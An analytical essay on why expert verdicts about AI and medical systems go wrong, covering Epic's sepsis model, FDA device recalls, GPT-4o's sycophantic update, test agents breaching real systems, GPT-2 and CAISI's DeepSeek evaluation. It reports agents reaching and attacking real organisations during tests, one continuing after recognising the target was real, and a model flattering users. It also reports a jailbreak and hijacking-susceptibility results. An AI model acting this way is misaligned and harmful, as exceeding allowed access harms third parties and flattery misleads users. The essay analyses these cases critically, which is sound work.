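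Epic put the accuracy of its sepsis model at 76% to 83%. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 63%. The model set off alerts for 18% of the patients but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis.

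By their counts, patients with sepsis were only about 1.9 times as likely as other patients to set off an alert. An alert therefore raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%. The absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%, so a nurse who was reassured by that would have been making a serious mistake.

This was partly a stretched verdict, although it looks like a false pass. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan test, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and counted it as starting when doctors intervened. The model had learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed, whereas hospitals wanted a warning before doctors noticed it. Results also varied widely from place to place, with scores in outside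 tests ranging from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figure was therefore about right for some hospitals and badly wrong for others.

In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and got scores of 82% to 92%, which fits Epic's own figures of 83% to 86%. The old model scored 65% to 84% there. When the new model was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

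The new version is clearly better, but how much better depends on the hospital. By the reported figures, an alert multiplies the odds that a patient has sepsis by about 3.5 at Michigan and by about 15 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The scores also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a standard blood count had come back. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Nobody has yet shown that the new version saves lives, and the test wasn't designed to measure that.

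Hospitals commonly adopt tools like this without testing them locally, which is the check that was skipped in the earlier example. Bad news about a tool also spreads slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model.

### Recalls of medical devices

No regulator had vouched for the accuracy Epic claimed. Most AI medical devices in the United States do have an official verdict, clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Nearly all of them are cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, but not that patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in the evidence can carry over from one device to the next, because a manufacturer can compare its device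 to an earlier one that nobody tested properly either. When a patient hears that the FDA has cleared three similar devices, all three clearances may rest on the same thin evidence.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. It found that 60 of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 109 concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that clearance often misses faults that ordinary use soon reveals.

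The 6% isn't the FDA's false-pass rate. An American recall can mean a correction to a device that stays in use, so some of the 60 were probably safe enough. Other devices may be giving wrong answers that nobody has noticed. Publicly traded companies accounted for 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push those companies to launch too quickly. Alternatively, those companies may have more customers, who find more faults. If so, a clean record may only show that few people have used a device.

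The odds of a recall were also nearly three times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. This doesn't prove that a lack of validation caused the recalls, but hospitals can look up whether a device has any reported validation before they buy it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it told people what they wanted to hear. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, so many people were exposed even in those few days.

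OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company released the update. The automated test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't call it sycophantic. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' feedback, and later described this as "the wrong call".

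OpenAI's private decision to release the update was a false pass, but what the public had was closer to an outdated verdict. Assessments of the original GPT-4o, such as the one METR published in August 2024, didn't cover the new personality. OpenAI hadn't announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle.

The users' approval was also part of the problem, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to flattery. In the disputes over Babylon and Claude, users and outsiders noticed faults that a company's tests had missed, but here the experts noticed something that the trial users liked. When the two groups disagree, a company should find out why before release, which OpenAI could have done by testing directly for flattery. It has since added such tests and said that it will block a launch over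 behaviour like this even if the statistics look good.

### When agents under test reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The break-ins refute the companies' safety verdicts only if those verdicts covered such incidents, so we need to know what anyone had certified beforehand.

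The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows very little about what follows when an expert verdict is wrong. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so the public had no verdict on it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a public model, but Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, notes that it and the other models ran with reduced safeguards.

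Anthropic had published verdicts on two of the three models involved in its own incidents, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, to measure what the models could do without them, and that those safeguards would have blocked what happened. If so, the incidents don't refute a verdict about the public versions, but outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim.

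METR's study of the risk of agents getting out of control inside four companies was the closest thing to a relevant outside verdict. It covered February and March 2026, before the first of Anthropic's incidents in April.

The Anthropic models in these incidents still had their safety training, and Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. This is evidence against any general claim that the model can be trusted to behave well, though it has little bearing on the public version's safeguards. A newer test model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three cases.

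The incidents also cast doubt on the testers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests had misunderstood each other and neither had checked. Responsibility was spread between a developer and an assessor, although Anthropic said it would treat the faults as its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an official assessor that had deliberately given it internet access. Somebody who doesn't fully control a test may also misread its results. But Anthropic found the problem in only 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, so it would be an overreaction to throw out the rest.

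People can also read more into an investigation's verdict than it covers. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's staff had seen models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the tests. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed these missed warnings itself, but the independent investigators did not look into how the company missed them.

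### GPT-2

Verdicts of "unsafe" can fail in the same ways. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user typed. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over the next few months it released larger versions. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

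OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks like a false alarm if it is read as a verdict that the model was too dangerous to release, since GPT-2 was feeble by today's standards. But OpenAI made a weaker claim, saying that it wasn't sure its decision was right and calling it an experiment. Under Coleman's rule, waiting nine months can be a reasonable bet even if the danger never appears, because the loss from waiting was small. The lack of evidence of misuse also proves less than it seems to, since competent spammers don't disclose which software they use.

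The delay slowed researchers somewhat, but it may have done more harm to OpenAI's credibility. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a developer says that a new model is dangerous. That is a fair point about the developer's record, but it shouldn't count for much against a warning that comes with detailed test results, because OpenAI's worry in 2019 was mostly a guess about what people would do.

### DeepSeek

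The American government's warning about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did come with test results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and published the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

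Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim went beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested three models from one company, and its findings can't show that a French or Canadian model is dangerous. Lutnick also called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that American AI "dominates", so readers had reason to wonder whether the department was promoting American industry rather than assessing a danger.

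Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with the safeguards removed, went much further in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the evaluation "a political hit piece". He pointed out that it contained no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors, and accused the government of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends the user's data to China, and running a downloaded copy of the model on your own computer, which doesn't. He also complained that CAISI had used private tests that nobody else could repeat and hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, which anyone can download and modify.

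Some of this is right. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. CAISI's results therefore don't show what DeepSeek does with anyone's data. But the comparison did include one open American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Private tests also have an advantage, because a developer can't train its model on the answers. And even without a back door, a company could be harmed if its email assistant obeyed a stranger's instructions.

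Hartford's explanation that DeepSeek spent less on safety training may be true, but it doesn't make the models any safer. The 94% is a serious warning for a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public. It matters less for a criminal, because he can remove the safeguards from any open model that he runs himself.

In May 2026 CAISI published a result in DeepSeek's favour, which we wouldn't expect if it wanted only to make Chinese AI look bad. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the best American ones but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In 2025 CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more, so anyone still repeating that about DeepSeek in general was relying on an outdated verdict. This doesn't rule out political pressure on CAISI, but the measurements look sound, nobody seems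 to have shown that they were a false alarm, and the problem was mostly how a politician used them.

### Why false alarms are hard to see

OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 and DeepSeek's models were already public, so people could compare both warnings with what happened. Nobody can make that comparison when a developer or regulator permanently withholds a system. Wrongly withholding the chatbot from the earlier example, which would save 1,000 lives a year and cause 10 deaths, would result in 990 more deaths a year, but the families of the 1,000 people it would have saved would not know that it could have helped. If the chatbot were released, the families of the 10 people whose deaths it caused might well find out what went wrong.

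This can mislead an assessor about her own performance. If the public finds out only about unsafe chatbots that passed, switching from the lenient pass mark in the earlier example to the strict one seems to cut her mistakes from 6 to 1. Her total actually rises from 10 to 21, because she fails many more safe chatbots. The strict mark might still be the right choice, but an assessor who judged by the publicly known mistakes would favour it even if it weren't.

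A developer that assesses its own product has the opposite incentive, because a false alarm immediately loses it sales, while the harm from a false pass may appear much later and may fall on other people. So whether false alarms go unnoticed depends a lot on who does the assessment.

One way to check for a false alarm is to release a system in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A hospital could let 10,000 patients use a chatbot that an assessor had failed, while a pharmacist reads every answer before the patient sees it. After a few months, it would be much clearer whether the assessor was right. A staged release isn't possible when the feared harm is a pandemic, because the trial itself could cause one.

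### Losing trust

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, had far more effect than good news, such as a year without any reported problems. The only good news that had much effect was that local people and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

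Slovic thought that people notice bad news more than good news, because a safe day, unlike an accident, isn't an event, and that they find the sources of bad news more believable. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so never learn of any improvement.

The comparison in his experiment isn't quite fair, because a cover-up is a much bigger event than a quiet year. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the exercise in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), asking 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people who already had clear views, for or against, mostly gave more weight to the news that suited them. The asymmetry was clearest among people whose views fell in the middle.

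If this is true of AI, an assessor that wrongly passes a system will mainly lose the trust of people who hadn't made up their minds. Enthusiasts will call the failure a freak accident, and opponents will say they knew it all along. Both studies also measured what people said about imaginary events. ChatGPT use grew after the GPT-4o episode, from 500 million weekly users that April to 800 million by October, according to OpenAI. But people can go on relying on something they no longer trust, as Baier's shoppers showed.

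Slovic's asymmetry, that trust is easier to lose than to gain, is often rational under Bayes' theorem. Suppose a competent assessor gives the right verdict 99% of the time and an incompetent one 90% of the time. Each correct verdict multiplies the odds that an assessor is competent by only 1.1, because incompetent assessors are usually right too. One wrong verdict divides those odds by 10, and the assessor would need about 24 correct verdicts to restore them.

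That calculation applies only when the verdict itself was wrong. An assessor who certified a chatbot as safe for adults shouldn't lose trust because a school gave it to children. He probably will, though, since few people read more than the headline, so honest assessors have a reason to care how others use their verdicts.

### Remedies

Assessors can make people less likely to apply a verdict too broadly by stating what they tested, for whom and under what conditions. Every verdict should include these details, since stating them takes little effort. But people who repeat a verdict can leave them out. CAISI named the models it had tested, and Lutnick still talked about foreign AI in general. Assessors should therefore correct public misuses of their verdicts, although this is hard when the minister in charge is responsible for the misuse.

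An expiry date helps with outdated verdicts. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies new data confirming that the device works. Such a rule might have led hospitals to stop using the old Epic model sooner. For chatbots, a fixed expiry date is too slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so a verdict on it should have lapsed with each one. Expiry could also remove a safe system from use just because nobody had time to retest it, which is a problem when people rely on that system. Wong, Currey and colleagues couldn't switch off the sepsis alerts to run a cleaner experiment because the hospitals depended on them.

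Incident reports help people discover that a verdict has failed, and one report can lead to another. Anthropic searched its own records only because OpenAI had disclosed its incident. Outsiders might never have found out otherwise, since the two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. The main limit of incident reporting is that it depends on somebody looking for failures and then choosing to disclose them, which the law may not require. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover an internal model like OpenAI's prototype.

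Public databases collect the incidents that become public, but they vary in quality. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that doesn't mention that the models were running without their usual safeguards. Readers need that fact to tell whether the incident showed an expert verdict to be wrong.

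When a verdict proves wrong, somebody should withdraw it, and the system too if it is dangerous. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in about a day because it ran the model on its own computers. Nobody can do that with an open model, because copies remain on other people's machines. Withdrawal can be slow even for ordinary products. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. News of a withdrawal also has to reach the people who relied on the verdict, or they will carry on as before. A public register showing whether each verdict is still valid would help, especially if hospitals and schools had to check it before buying a system.

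The remaining remedy is to make assessors liable for their mistakes, which would make them somewhat less like Coleman's advisers and more like his guarantors. Courts have been wary of this. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to make careless accountants liable to a lender who had relied on their audit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Assessors would face something close to this if they were liable to the hundreds of millions of people who rely on their verdict about an AI system.

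The PIP breast implant case shows how slowly liability can work. The French company PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them around the world until 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, but PIP had hidden the silicone from TÜV Rheinland's inspectors. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty to inspect products or make surprise visits unless it has signs that something is wrong. A Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women only in 2021.

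Unlimited liability could also drive good assessors away. Suppose an assessor earns $500,000 for testing a model and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will miss a fault that does $1 billion of damage. Her expected loss is $1 million, so she should turn the job down even if she is careful. Insurance would spread the risk, but an insurer would want to know her false-pass rate, and nobody knows that rate for the gravest dangers. It seems fairer to hold assessors liable for carelessness, such as claiming to have run a test they skipped, than for every disaster that follows an honest pass.

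Even then, nearly all the people who sue will be victims of false passes. Patients who would have benefited from a withheld chatbot can't show a court that they were among the 1,000 it would have saved. Assessors who pay damages only for false passes would therefore have the same incentive to say "unsafe" as officials punished only for false passes. The law could partly correct this by letting a developer recover its losses when an assessor carelessly fails a safe product. The developer would have to prove carelessness too, or developers could threaten lawsuits to silence honest warnings.
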